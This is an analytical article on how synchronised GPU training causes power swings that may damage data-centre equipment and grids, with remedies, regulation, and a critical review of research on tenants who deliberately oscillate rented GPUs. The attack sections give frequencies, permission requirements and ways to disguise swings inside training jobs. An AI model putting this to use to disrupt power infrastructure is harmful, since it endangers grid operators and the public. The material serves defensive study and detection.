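Computation can damage power equipment without an attacker. When thousands of GPUs train one large model, their power draw rises and falls together. People who build and supply data centres blame these swings for worn-out batteries and cracked turbines. Engineers have measured the swings well, but much of the evidence for the damage comes from anonymous sources.

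### Why thousands of GPUs act as one load

Training repeats the same cycle many times. Each GPU works through its own share of the data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The GPUs then combine their results so that every copy of the model makes the same change, and none can start the next cycle until they finish. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explains that a GPU draws close to its rated power while it calculates and can fall close to idle while it communicates with the others. These drops come at intervals ranging from less than a second to tens of seconds. The GPUs also pause together when the job saves a copy of the model so that it can resume after a failure.

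Unrelated programs peak at different times and partly cancel out, but the swings of a single job add up. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates the total for H100s that draw 700 W when busy and about 100 W when idle, if 90% of the power from the grid reaches them:

(700 W − 100 W) / 0.9 ≈ 667 W per GPU

For 100,000 GPUs, the swing would be 66.7 MW. This is close to the worst case, because it assumes that every GPU drops to idle at the same moment. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) found that the peaks of different GPUs were milliseconds apart even in synchronised training, but that offset makes little difference to a swing that lasts a second.

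Engineers already shorten the pauses by having GPUs communicate while they calculate, because idle GPUs bring in no revenue, but most jobs still have to wait at the end of each cycle. Training without synchronisation would avoid the wait, but Choukse and colleagues note that it can reduce the model's accuracy.

### The frequencies that worry grid engineers

Choukse and colleagues recorded the power of H100 racks during a large training job. Most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or one cycle every five seconds to three cycles a second. A grid has natural frequencies, just as a chip's power supply does, and a load that swings at one of them can build up an oscillation.

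| Frequency | What can oscillate |
|---|---|
| Below 1 Hz | Distant parts of a grid joined by long transmission lines |
| 1 to 2.5 Hz | Generators in the same power plant or in neighbouring plants |
| 7 Hz to over 100 Hz | The shafts of large turbines, which twist back and forth |

In January 2019, a faulty generating unit in Florida pushed about 200 MW back and forth until operators took it out of service. The oscillation caused no serious disruption. By the calculation above, about 300,000 H100s would produce a swing of that size, and Choukse and colleagues expect large training jobs to exceed it.

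The evidence for turbine damage is less complete. Choukse and colleagues describe the measured frequencies as close to those of turbine shafts, but they also say the shaft frequencies start at 7 Hz. A load that jumps abruptly also has weaker components at multiples of its main frequency, so a swing once a second could still disturb a shaft a little. They also write that several utilities have documented the effects of synchronised computing, but their source is the same document they cite for the Florida generator.

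Utilities can limit how fast a data centre's power rises or falls, how far it may vary from moment to moment, and how much of the variation may lie in a critical frequency range, such as 0.1 to 20 Hz. A data centre's ordinary protections do not enforce these limits, because they respond to average power. In the cluster described in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, the power supplies average their readings over one second, and the power-capping software averages over seven seconds. Averaging works for the circuit breakers, some of which can carry 20% more than their rating for about 45 seconds. But a job whose power swings once a second can stay within every average limit while subjecting the equipment to 86,400 cycles a day.

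### Filler computation

The quickest remedy is to run other work on the GPUs during the pauses. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that checks each GPU's activity every millisecond. When activity drops, Firefly runs matrix multiplications whose results nobody needs until the training job resumes. It could keep a GPU at its full rated power while slowing training by less than 5%.

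Even a 5% slowdown adds five days to a 100-day job. Firefly also occupied many processor cores just to read the GPUs' activity. It shared the GPU with the training job through MPS, so a fatal error in the filler could crash the training too.

Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a way to react quickly without relying on the GPU's own power readings. A second program keeps sending the GPU a tiny task and times how long it takes. The task finishes quickly when the GPU is idle and slowly when the training job is busy again. The filler can start or stop within about 5 milliseconds. Oracle demonstrates this on an artificial workload and calls the loss of speed minimal, without giving a figure.

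*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* reports the best result. Its filler runs all the time because power monitoring was too slow to switch it on and off. The filler frees part of the chip whenever its own instructions slow down, a sign that the training job needs the space. It can draw up to 800 W on a GPU with a limit of about 1,000 W. On a very large training cluster, it eliminated the regular power swings and slowed training by less than 3%.

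All three methods waste electricity on purpose. The filler is close to a power virus put to good use.

### A power floor inside the GPU

Nvidia built a second remedy into its GB200 systems. The GPU's power controller can limit how quickly the power draw rises and falls, and it can keep the draw above a floor by burning extra power when the program draws too little. If the program stays idle for longer than a set delay, the GPU lowers its power gradually.

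Raising a GPU's minimum power draw reduces its power swings but wastes more energy. A hypothetical GPU that draws 1,000 W for 80% of each cycle and 200 W for the rest has a swing of 800 W.

| Floor | Swing per GPU | Average power | Extra energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 W | 840 W | – |
| 65% of maximum | 350 W | 930 W | 11% |
| 90% of maximum | 100 W | 980 W | 17% |

Choukse and colleagues tested a 65% floor on real GB200s, but with an artificial load that switched on and off. They simulated the 90% floor using the power record from the H100 job. The job would have used 10.5% more energy, which is less than in the table, possibly because its pauses were shorter or its power fell less during them.

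The power floor cannot meet every utility's limit. It can be set no higher than 90% of the GPU's rated power, and brief peaks can still reach 110%, so the draw can vary by 20% of rated power. A 100 MW job could swing by 20 MW, twice what a utility with a 10 MW limit would accept.

The smoothing circuit also wears out with use, and Nvidia's software reports how much of its life remains. Choukse and colleagues consider its expected life reasonable compared with the five years a GPU typically lasts. Oracle puts that life at one to two years, depending on use. Neither source supports its estimate with test results. Both also have a commercial interest, since Oracle was promoting its own alternative and Nvidia engineers helped write the Choukse paper.

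### Storage in the rack

Capacitors or batteries can smooth the load without using extra power. They charge while the GPUs communicate and discharge while the GPUs calculate. Choukse and colleagues recommend placing them in each rack, so that the UPS and everything else between the rack and the grid carry a steady load. They only simulated this, but Nvidia has since built it.

NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes a power supply that is about half capacitors by volume and stores 65 joules for each GPU. NVIDIA measured the power entering one such unit while a language model was being trained, and the peak was 30% lower than with the old supply.

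The energy needed to level a load completely is

E = ΔP × d × (1 − d) × T

where ΔP is the size of the swing, d is the share of each cycle spent at high power and T is the length of the cycle. With the 800 W swing from the table and d = 0.8, each GPU needs 128 joules for every second of the cycle. If all 65 joules are usable, they can level a cycle of about half a second, or 2 Hz. A five-second cycle would need 640 joules, almost ten times as much. The capacitors can therefore remove fast swings but only reduce the slow ones, which are the ones that can disturb long transmission lines.

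The start and end of a job are harder still, because the power changes by a large amount and does not soon change back. Nvidia handles these changes separately, with a power cap that rises gradually at the start and a circuit that burns power at the end. Choukse and colleagues likewise recommend storage for the regular swings and GPU controls for the rest.

When several jobs share a site, the operator can also start them a few seconds apart so their power peaks do not coincide, as *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes. This adds almost no overhead, but it cannot help when one job fills the whole cluster.

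### Reports of worn-out equipment

The Bloomberg investigation *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026) draws on interviews with more than three dozen people who build, supply, finance or regulate data centres. Almost all said the physical strain was evident. The strength of the evidence for the individual claims varies widely.

| Reported problem | Who reported it |
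|---|---|
| Smoothing batteries replaced within months or even weeks | The Uptime Institute, which advises on reliability, and unnamed people who work with operators |
| Broken cranks on small gas engines | Several unnamed people |
| Cracked gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis | One unnamed person |
| Cracked turbines at smaller British data centres | Andrew Cunningham, chief executive of GeoPura |
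| Uptime closer to 80% at some sites | One unnamed person involved in financing |

The battery claim is the strongest because a named organisation makes it, as do others, and the cause is plausible: repeated charging and discharging can age a battery faster. A battery that smooths a two-second cycle charges and discharges 43,200 times a day, though each cycle may use only a little of its capacity.

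Cunningham is the named source for the British turbine failures, but his company supplies hydrogen for fuel cells that smooth power, so he benefits if customers worry about turbines. SpaceX, which owns xAI, did not respond to Malik's questions about Memphis. Turbines that supply a data centre directly are probably at more risk than those on a large grid, because they have few other customers to even out the swings in demand. But metal parts crack for many reasons, and Malik cites no engineering report that traces any of these failures to training.

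Uptime of 80% would mean 73 lost days a year. Microsoft requires 99.999% from a planned campus in West Texas, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. The campus's developer told Malik that extra engineering to meet this target had delayed first power from 2027 to 2028. The financier's figure should not serve as an estimate for the industry, because it applies only to some sites and power swings may not have caused all the lost time.

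Nvidia's own documentation gives some support to the general claim. *Power and Thermals*, part of its guide to the GB200, states that synchronised workloads cause failures in utility equipment, transformers and UPSs. Nvidia gives no example, but it has little reason to invent faults that its own products cause, even if it also sells the remedy.

### What the grid regulator asked for

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's power grids, sent the industry recommendations on large loads in September 2025. The replies showed that companies generally lacked adequate procedures, and on 4 May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), with seven "essential actions". It was only the third such alert in NERC's 58 years,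 according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026).

NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports sudden drops in large computing loads and "significant oscillations that occur in seconds". Both happen too fast for grid operators to respond. While preparing the alert, NERC (2026) wrote that existing planning studies had failed to predict the losses of load. A sudden disconnection is a different problem from the repeated swings of a training job, so the alert supports concern about computing loads in general more than it confirms damage from training.

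NERC addressed the alert to the registered companies that plan and run the grid, so it placed no direct duty on data centres, although Malik writes that it required big data centres to respond by 3 August. Texas RE, a regional reliability body, lists the recipients as transmission planners, owners and operators, and the organisations that balance and coordinate supply. One action is for planners to list the technical data they need from computing loads. The alert would therefore affect a data centre mainly through its utility, which may ask for more information or set stricter conditions for a connection.

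Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) explains that the recipients had to answer 33 questions by the August deadline but face no penalty for failing to carry out the actions. E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid* reports that NERC is preparing mandatory data-centre standards, which would need approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission.

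### From accident to attack

If an ordinary training job can wear out batteries while every GPU stays within its limits, a hostile program could do the same. The operator would have trouble telling the two apart because both draw power in a regular rhythm, and even pointless computation isn't suspicious when operators run it themselves as filler.

Scale is the main obstacle to a deliberate attack. The companies that train on 100,000 GPUs usually own them or rent them for long periods, so they suffer from any damage themselves. By the earlier calculation, a tenant with 100 H100s could produce a swing of about 67 kW, which would be negligible on a large grid but might matter at a small site with its own generator. An attacker could also choose the timing of the swings, whereas an honest engineer tries to keep the pauses short.

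Smoothing designed for honest jobs also limits such a tenant. A power floor applies to the GPU's draw, whatever program is running. With a 90% floor, the 800 W swing in the example shrinks to 100 W, so an attacker would need eight times as many GPUs for the same effect. Filler computation offers much less protection because it usually runs beside the customer's own job and needs the customer's cooperation. In the 100 MW-scale cluster, a single setting in the job's software environment turns it on, so an attacker could leave it off.

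A tenant needs root or administrator permissions to enable, disable or adjust the GPU's built-in smoothing, according to NVIDIA's *Power Smoothing Information*. As with the power limit, this normally rules out tenants in containers but not those who rent a whole server. Choukse and colleagues note that most large cloud companies give virtual machines direct access to their GPUs. They say developers can set the smoothing from the machine that uses the GPU, and the cloud provider can set it through a separate management connection.

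It is unclear whose setting applies if the provider and the tenant disagree. According to NVIDIA's manual for its management tool, an administrator's overrides take precedence over the values in the selected profile, including the floor. NVIDIA does not specify there whether a provider can also stop a tenant with root access from disabling smoothing altogether. Until NVIDIA clarifies this, a provider that rents out whole machines would be unwise to rely on the floor as a security control. It could at least check regularly, through the management connection, that smoothing is still on.

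A tenant might also exploit the smoothing without turning it off. Since the circuit wears down with use, a program that kept forcing the GPU to its floor would shorten the circuit's life and waste the provider's electricity, though nobody has published a test of this. Choukse and colleagues also want a final safeguard that monitors the whole data centre for dangerous frequencies, slows the GPUs when it detects them, and disconnects circuits if that fails. This would protect the grid, but it would also cut off honest customers if it could not identify the job responsible.

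Capacitors in the rack are harder to bypass, because they are part of the power supply and work with any program. But if a power swing lasts longer than their stored energy can cover, the rest of it reaches the building's supply.

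## Rented GPUs used as an oscillating load

A tenant who keeps switching rented GPUs between heavy work and idling turns them into an oscillating electrical load. Two papers from 2026 examine whether this could disrupt a data centre's power supply or the grid around it. *Bit2Watt*, by three researchers at Zhejiang University, considers swings that repeat thousands of times a second on a small local grid that runs mostly on solar and similar sources. *Rented Oscillations*, by Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues, considers much slower swings, up to about five a second, on a national grid.

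In both papers, the attacker needs a large number of GPUs in one area but no administrator rights. Alexakis and colleagues therefore assume he uses false identities to get around the provider's per-customer limit. The evidence in both papers comes from small laboratory set-ups, one authorised test on a supercomputer, and simulations, and neither team attacked a commercial cloud service.

### Constant-power loads

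An electric heater draws less current when the mains voltage falls. A server draws more, because its power supply keeps the voltage steady for the chips and takes in whatever power they need. Engineers call this a constant-power load:

I = P / V

If the voltage changes slightly, the current changes by −P/V² amperes for each volt. For small changes, the server therefore behaves like a resistor with a negative value:

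R = −V² / P

A server that draws 1 kW from a 230 V supply has an incremental resistance of about −53 ohms. Negative resistance adds energy to an oscillation, whereas ordinary resistance damps it by removing energy. If the rest of the circuit doesn't remove the added energy fast enough, a small disturbance grows.

The Zhejiang researchers measured this behaviour in a room with about 100 GPUs. They moved the supply voltage between roughly 225 and 195 V ten times. A heater would have lost about a quarter of its power at the lower voltage, but the room's power draw stayed within about 1.5% of normal on average. The measurement is convincing, but it describes normal operation, since GPUs have the same negative resistance whether or not an attacker controls them.

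### Harmonic distortion

Mains voltage rises and falls in a smooth wave, 50 or 60 times a second. Ideally the current has the same shape. Power Integrations (2017) explains that a power supply with a rectifier, the part that turns alternating current into direct current, draws current in a different shape. Engineers describe such a shape as a sum of smooth waves, one at the mains frequency and others, called harmonics, at multiples of it. Total harmonic distortion, or THD, compares the two:

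THD = √(I₂² + I₃² + I₄² + …) / I₁

I₁ is the current at the mains frequency, I₂ the current at twice that frequency, and so on.

Harmonics heat the wiring and deliver almost no useful power. According to Texas Instruments, power supplies above 75 W therefore need a power factor correction circuit, which makes the current follow the voltage. *AI Load Dynamics* (2025) gives the usual North American limit as less than 5% total harmonic distortion (THD) at the point where a site joins the shared grid.

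High THD figures are easy to misread. *Bit2Watt* equates its worst result, 46.8%, with nearly half of the current doing no productive work, and The Next Web's *A cloud tenant could rattle the power grid* (2026) repeats that the simulated grid wasted nearly half its current. But currents at different frequencies add up by their squares, so the total current is

I = I₁ × √(1 + THD²)

With a THD of 46.8%, the total RMS current is 10% higher than it would be without harmonics, and the heat in a wire of fixed resistance is 22% higher. The added current is far less than half the total, but the extra heat is a serious burden for equipment near its limit.

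### Fast swings on real hardware

The Zhejiang team first measured the 12-volt lines that feed individual GPUs, testing six Nvidia models. A program written for the purpose produced power swings of 135 W at up to 5,000 a second on an A100, and reached 6,000 a second on a GeForce RTX 4090. A second method hid the swings in the training of GPT-2. It reached only 3,000 a second on the A100, and the researchers could not set the rate precisely. But it produced larger swings, of 215 W on a card rated at 250 W, and a provider would find it harder to distinguish from ordinary training.

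These results leave little doubt that software can change a GPU's power draw thousands of times a second. But the measurements come from the GPU's side of the server's power supply, so they don't show what fluctuations reach the building.

The team built a miniature grid with a total demand of about 8 kW. A grid simulator, imitation solar panels, a battery and an inverter, which turns the panels' direct current into alternating current, supplied three workstations with six GPUs, along with water heaters, light bulbs and other household loads. The workstations' current passed through their own power supplies, a power distribution unit (PDU) and an uninterruptible power supply (UPS).

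The server power supplies absorbed most of the fast variation. THD fell at the power supplies and at the PDU during the attack. The researchers attribute the drop partly to this filtering and partly to the higher current at the mains frequency, which makes the same harmonics a smaller share of the total.

The UPS was affected more. Inside it, a rectifier feeds direct current to an inverter, and the voltage between the two should be steady. During the attack, the ripple on that voltage rose from 0.45% to 2.82%, above the limit suggested in a UPS manufacturer's specification. Some low harmonics in the current that the UPS drew from the miniature grid also rose sharply. The researchers think the rapid changes pushed the UPS into limiting its current, which converted a fast disturbance into a slower one.

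This is the strongest evidence in the paper that a tenant's program can disturb equipment outside the server. The comparison is weak, however, because the GPUs drew considerably more current during the attack than before it, and ripple can rise with load alone. Texas Instruments' *UCC28070A* (2012), a data sheet for a power-supply controller, states that the low-frequency ripple in that kind of input stage depends only on the input power. The UPS may behave similarly. A test with the same six GPUs at steady full power would have separated the effect of the oscillation from that of the higher load. The paper reports no shutdown of the test bed.

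### A thousand GPUs in a simulation

The most alarming figures come from a simulated grid with a total load of 1 MW, about a quarter of it from GPUs and the rest from background demand such as household appliances. The attacker controlled up to 1,000 RTX 3090s, all raising and lowering their power draw at exactly the same time.

Total harmonic distortion at the grid connection reached 46.8% when inverters supplied 90% of the power. When they supplied only 10%, it was still 19.6%, above the 13% guideline the researchers use for comparison. The difference fits their explanation that inverters can amplify certain fast disturbances. In a separate test, they found that a small inverter kit responded much more strongly at some high frequencies than at others.

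The simulated grid also became unstable. Engineers measure stability with the damping ratio, written ζ. In a simple oscillation, each swing is larger or smaller than the one before by a factor of

e^(−2πζ / √(1 − ζ²))

When the attacker controlled 200 GPUs, ζ was 0.46, so each swing would be about 4% as large as the last and the oscillation would vanish almost at once. With 1,000 GPUs, ζ fell to −0.27. Each swing would then be nearly six times as large as the last, until some limit or protection intervened. (The minus sign is missing in one place in the paper, but a positive value would mean a stable grid.)

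Both results depend on how the simulation represents the GPUs. The printed formula for their combined power is

P = 50 + 200 sin(2πft) kW

where f is the number of swings per second. A sine varies between −1 and 1, so this power varies between 250 kW and −150 kW. It is negative for about 42% of the time, when the GPUs would be sending power back to the grid. GPUs cannot do that. The full range of 400 kW also means 400 W for each of the 1,000 cards, although an RTX 3090 is rated at 350 W.

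A second formula converts this power into a current, which it caps at 10 A only when the GPUs are drawing power. The simulated power supply has a target voltage of 500 V. If the formula uses watts, the GPUs could therefore draw at most 5 kW but return up to 150 kW, so on average they would supply power. If it uses kilowatts, the cap never takes effect.

The simulation's code may differ from the printed formulas. If the researchers meant the GPUs to vary between 50 and 250 kW, a correct formula would be 150 + 100 sin(2πft), which has half the printed swing. Either way, 46.8% and −0.27 are not reliable estimates for a real site until someone repeats the simulation with a load that never goes negative.

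Perfect timing is another generous assumption, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has achieved it across a large group of GPUs. They calculated that random timing errors with a standard deviation of 100 microseconds would reduce the amplitude of a 2,000 Hz swing by about 20%, but that figure appears to describe only the peaks. The same errors also raise the troughs, because some GPUs are still working when most have stopped. For a square wave, the distance from trough to peak shrinks by about 42%.

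The paper also reports a simulated blackout on a model of the European transmission network, in which a disturbance equal to 2% of the total load led to the loss of about 81% of it. On an illustrative network carrying 300 GW, 2% would be 6 GW, about what 8.6 million H100s draw at full power. The simulation shows what might follow such a disturbance, but it is not evidence that a tenant could cause one.

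### Watt2Bit and the relay curve

The researchers use the name Watt2Bit for a possible feedback from the power system to the computers. They describe a vicious circle in which distorted current overheats power equipment or triggers its protection, and the servers then lose power. This is the paper's most important claim about denial of service, and the one with the least evidence. Nobody shut down a server this way, and the claim rests on a heating calculation and a standard curve for protective relays.

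Including harmonics up to the fiftieth raises the calculated heat in the power equipment by 17.8%. Much of the increase comes from resistance rising with frequency, because fast-changing current crowds towards the surface of a conductor. If resistance stayed constant, an 8.5% increase in current would produce the same extra heat. Over months, the extra heat could age the equipment faster. Whether it would trip a temperature sensor depends on how hot the equipment already is.

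The relay argument needs more explanation. A protective relay measures the current in a circuit and tells a breaker when to open. Many use the "standard inverse" curve of the International Electrotechnical Commission, which allows less time for a larger overload:

t = M × 0.14 / [(I / I(set))^0.02 − 1]

Here t is the time in seconds before the relay trips, I is the current, and I(set) is the threshold the engineer chooses. The engineer also chooses M, the time multiplier, usually so that the relay nearest a fault trips before the ones further upstream.

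When the current is twice the threshold, the relay trips after 0.14 / (2^0.02 − 1), or about 10, seconds with a multiplier of 1, and after about 2 seconds with a multiplier of 0.2. Schneider Electric's *Appendix D IEC255 Inverse Time Tables* lists 10.03 seconds for the first case. A relay manual, *F60 Feeder Protection System*, lists 2.006 seconds for the second.

| Current compared with the threshold | Trip time, multiplier 1 | Trip time, multiplier 0.2 |
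|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 73 s | 15 s |
| 1.5 times | 17 s | 3.4 s |
| 2 times | 10 s | 2.0 s |

*Bit2Watt* states that doubling the current causes a trip within about two seconds. This is true for a relay with a low multiplier, but not for the curve in general.

The larger problem is that the simulated harmonics are far too weak to double the current. By the formula for total current, the worst simulated distortion raises it by only 10%, and doubling it through harmonics alone would take a THD of 173%. GPUs can double a circuit's current by going from idle to full power, but honest customers' GPUs do this too, so the relay's threshold has to allow for it. The exception is an oversubscribed site, where the attacker could cause a trip without any fast switching.

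A trip would also disconnect the attacker's GPUs if they were on the same circuit. That would interrupt service for everyone on that circuit, but it would end the oscillation.

### Slower swings and a supercomputer

Alexakis and colleagues accept that tenants can produce power swings of thousands of cycles a second, but argue that a data centre's power electronics largely absorb them. Their attacker therefore uses slower swings, which pass through. The attacker causes harm by running many training jobs in step. Each job is deliberately inefficient, so that its GPUs spend a good part of each cycle waiting, and on its own it looks like the work of a careless customer.

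To find out how fast such an attacker could switch the load, the team programmed one workstation GPU, an RTX PRO 4500 Blackwell, to alternate between high and low power at different rates. They recorded the power drawn from its PSU and compared it with a perfect rectangular wave. The match was best below about 2 Hz and got worse up to about 5 Hz. Above that, the power no longer followed the programmed pattern.

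They then ran a test, with permission, on one of the world's twenty fastest supercomputers. Its GPUs were not yet available, so they used ordinary processors and changed the load once a second. In a laboratory about 1 km away that shared a substation with the supercomputer, the voltage began to rise and fall once a second by a total of 0.2 V.

On a 230 V supply, a change of 0.2 V is less than 0.1%, which would not trouble any normal equipment. The result is valuable because the voltage changed in someone else's building on a real power network, which the Zhejiang team could not show with its test bed. Alexakis and colleagues attribute the small effect to their small share of the machine and to its batteries and flywheels. They do not give the size of the power swing, so nobody can use the result to predict what a larger group of processors would do.

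The rest of their attack is simulated. In their model of a data centre, a single job carrying the whole training load makes the site's power swing by 58% of its average. If many unrelated jobs share the load, the swing is 12%, because the jobs are rarely synchronised. For N equal jobs with random timing, the combined swing is typically about 1/√N of what it would be if they were all synchronised, or a tenth for 100 jobs.

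But a few large jobs can undo this averaging. When three jobs carried 40% of the load, the site's load swung by 29% even though they were not coordinated. Two jobs that repeat at 0.9 and 1.2 Hz come back into step every 1/(1.2 − 0.9) = 3.3 seconds. The load at a site that rents to many customers can therefore oscillate by accident.

The team also simulated how generators would respond. Generators have controllers that counteract oscillations, but the controllers' output is limited. Once a large swing in load drove them to their limits, they stopped counteracting the oscillation, and the most exposed generator oscillated almost nine times as much as a simpler calculation predicted. The researchers had reduced that generator's inertia by 30% to make the effect easier to see. Reaching the limits required swings of several megawatts or more, which would take thousands of GPUs in one region.

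Data centres have already caused grid oscillations without an attacker. Alexakis and colleagues cite a sustained 14.7 Hz oscillation that began at a data centre in Dominion Energy's network. Their GPU could not vary its power draw that quickly, so the site's power electronics are a more likely cause than the power swings of a training job.

### Why one team found 6,000 Hz and the other 5 Hz

The two limits differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Much of the gap probably comes from where each team attached its meter. The Zhejiang researchers measured the lines between the power supply (PSU) and the GPU. Alexakis and colleagues recorded power "drawn from its PSU", which could mean either side of the supply. They attribute a brief overshoot in their readings to the PSU's response, which suggests they measured on the mains side.

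A power supply's capacitors store energy, so they can smooth out fast swings in power but not slow ones. *AI Load Dynamics* gives a typical reserve of about 20 milliseconds, so a supply delivering 1,000 W can provide roughly 20 joules if the mains fails. If the GPU's power swings by 200 W, with half of each cycle spent at the higher level, the storage formula in the previous section gives 50 joules divided by the number of cycles per second. This is 0.01 joules at 5,000 Hz, which the capacitors can easily supply, but 50 joules at 1 Hz, which is more than they hold, so the change has to come from the mains.

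The power supply's controls have a similar effect. Texas Instruments explains that the circuit adjusting the input current to match the load must respond much more slowly than twice the mains frequency, or it would distort that current. It can follow a load that changes once a second but not one that changes 5,000 times a second.

Alexakis and colleagues give a formula for how much of a swing passes through both the server supplies and the UPS. Putting their settings into it gives these results:

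| Swings per second | Share of the swing that reaches the grid |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 100% |
| 100 | About 10% |
| 2,000 | About 0.01% |

The formula supports their view that the fast swings in *Bit2Watt* would mostly stay inside the building. But it applies only to a system that responds in proportion to the disturbance, so it cannot represent what the Zhejiang team saw in its UPS, where fast changes apparently forced the equipment into a different mode and came out as slower ones. How a large commercial UPS would behave is unknown.

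The measuring point may not fully explain the difference between the two results. If Alexakis and colleagues measured the output of the PSU, their limit must come from something else, since the Zhejiang team recorded much faster changes there. The Alexakis team's control program or meter could have been too slow. The teams also ran different tests, with one looking for the fastest power swing of a useful size and the other requiring the power to follow a given shape.

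The measurements suggest that fast swings mainly threaten equipment inside the data centre, while slow ones mainly threaten the grid. As with ordinary training jobs, energy storage in the rack would help more against fast swings.

### Finding the jobs responsible and retiming them

When a site's power starts to oscillate, the operator has to find out which jobs are responsible. Alexakis and colleagues calculate how much weaker the oscillation would be without each job. If p is the amount by which one job's power differs from its own average, and q is the same quantity for all the other jobs combined, the job's contribution is

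ΔE = ∫p² dt + 2∫pq dt

The first term is the job's own swing. The second, usually larger, depends on the job's timing relative to the rest of the site. Suppose a job swings by 1 MW either side of its average while the rest of the site swings by 10 MW. If they move together, the job's contribution per second is 1 + 20 = 21. If they move in opposite directions, it is 1 − 20 = −19, so removing the job would make the oscillation worse.

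In a simulated site with 5,040 groups of machines, the method ranked all 3,455 groups in the three largest jobs above every other group. The test was favourable because all the machines in each large job moved exactly together. The method also cannot identify an attacker because, as the researchers make clear, an honest job that happens to move with the rest scores just as high as a hostile one.

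Their remedy works for both. The operator slows the jobs slightly until they all repeat at the same rate or a multiple of it, then delays some of them so that one is busy while another waits. This cancels the swings in power and hardly changes the average.

The team tested this with 20 servers that drew about 9 kW in total. The servers had no GPUs, so they used ordinary processors to imitate the power pattern of training. A computer simulating the Saudi Arabian grid scaled their measured power up to represent a data centre averaging 1 GW. The attack began after about 7.5 seconds. The system detected it within one cycle, and retiming reduced the oscillation from 199 to 31 MW. The frequency of a nearby simulated generator became 70% steadier.

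The experiment multiplied the load of 20 servers by more than 100,000 to represent an enormous site. Coordinating 20 machines in one laboratory is much easier than coordinating the jobs of many customers. The operator must also be able to pause a customer's job, and a hostile customer could keep trying to resynchronize his jobs.

Retiming also works less well on irregular jobs. In simulation, it kept its full effect when cycle lengths varied by up to 3%. At 10%, it removed only 40% to 50% of the oscillation's energy, which made the swing 23% to 29% smaller. Variation of 10% is realistic enough that *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses it in its model of training.

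The loss of speed seems modest. In a simulation of two data centres in different cities, slowing one job by 6% kept about 97% of the combined throughput. Retiming also uses no extra electricity, unlike filler computation.

### What monitoring tools can see

A meter needs more than two readings per cycle to record a swing properly. The table uses the rates that the Zhejiang team achieved with common tools.

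| Tool | What it measures | Readings per second | Fastest swing it could record |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVML, Nvidia's monitoring interface | One GPU | 450 | Just under 225 Hz |
| RAPL, Intel's energy counter | The main processor | 1,000 | Just under 500 Hz |
| BMC | One server | 1,000 | Just under 500 Hz |
| PDU | One rack | 1 | Just under 0.5 Hz |

None of these tools could record a swing of several thousand hertz. Their real limits are probably lower than those in the table, because a program can request readings faster than the sensor produces new ones. Jiang and colleagues found that Nvidia's interface updated only about 40 times a second, and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) also gives its rate as tens of updates a second. The review *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) warns that readings this slow understate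 the peaks.

The GPU and server tools sample fast enough to capture the slow swings in *Rented Oscillations*, but the rack meter does not. If a rack's power rises and falls exactly once a second and the meter takes one reading a second, every reading falls at the same point in the cycle and the graph shows a flat line. If the power swings 1.2 times a second, the graph shows a false swing that repeats every five seconds.

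A slightly faster meter would make detection much easier. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a meter on a whole data centre that took at least two readings a second detected at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods when no training was running. The method tracks the regular rhythm of training, even as it drifts, but other loads with a similar rhythm also trigger it. To cover the full range up to 5 Hz, an operator would need more than ten readings a second, still a very low rate for an electrical instrument.

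Identifying what a program is doing depends on what the operator measures as well as how often. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used only one set of readings per second but combined power with temperature, clock speeds, memory use and data traffic. Gargiulo and Kulp cite its accuracy as 98.2% on average and 43% against the most effective disguise.

The Zhejiang researchers tested a simple detector on their own attacks. It performed poorly with the data cloud companies normally collect, and the attack hidden in training was always harder to detect than the purpose-built program. Detection improved substantially with sensors that measured electromagnetic emissions from the power line and the GPU's voltage regulator. Because the researchers wrote both the attacks and the detector, an independent test could find detection easier or harder.

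### Detection from the supply current

Several researchers have used fast current probes to find out what a GPU is running. They want inspectors to be able to verify international agreements on AI by checking for secret training without trusting the owner's software. A cloud company could use the same equipment to check what tenants it doesn't trust are running.

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cable of an H200 and took 10 million readings a second. From five seconds of data, their software told training, inference and other programs apart with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not seen. Most of the useful information was below about 20 kHz, a range that includes the fastest swings in *Bit2Watt*.

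Storing 10 million two-byte readings a second would take 20 megabytes a second for each GPU, or 2 terabytes a second for 100,000 GPUs. Gargiulo and Kulp found that accuracy hardly changed when they kept only one reading in 256, which would cut the total to about 8 gigabytes a second. A small processor beside each probe could analyse the readings and send only alarms.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes software that learned only what permitted work looks like and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. A program written to oscillate the GPU's power would probably also trigger an alarm, because the software was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the GPU ran unrelated programs.

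The test used one GPU and one small AI model. The method works only if the original recordings of permitted work are complete and genuine. The probe cannot directly measure very slow changes in current, so an operator would still need an ordinary power meter to measure swings that occur about once a second.

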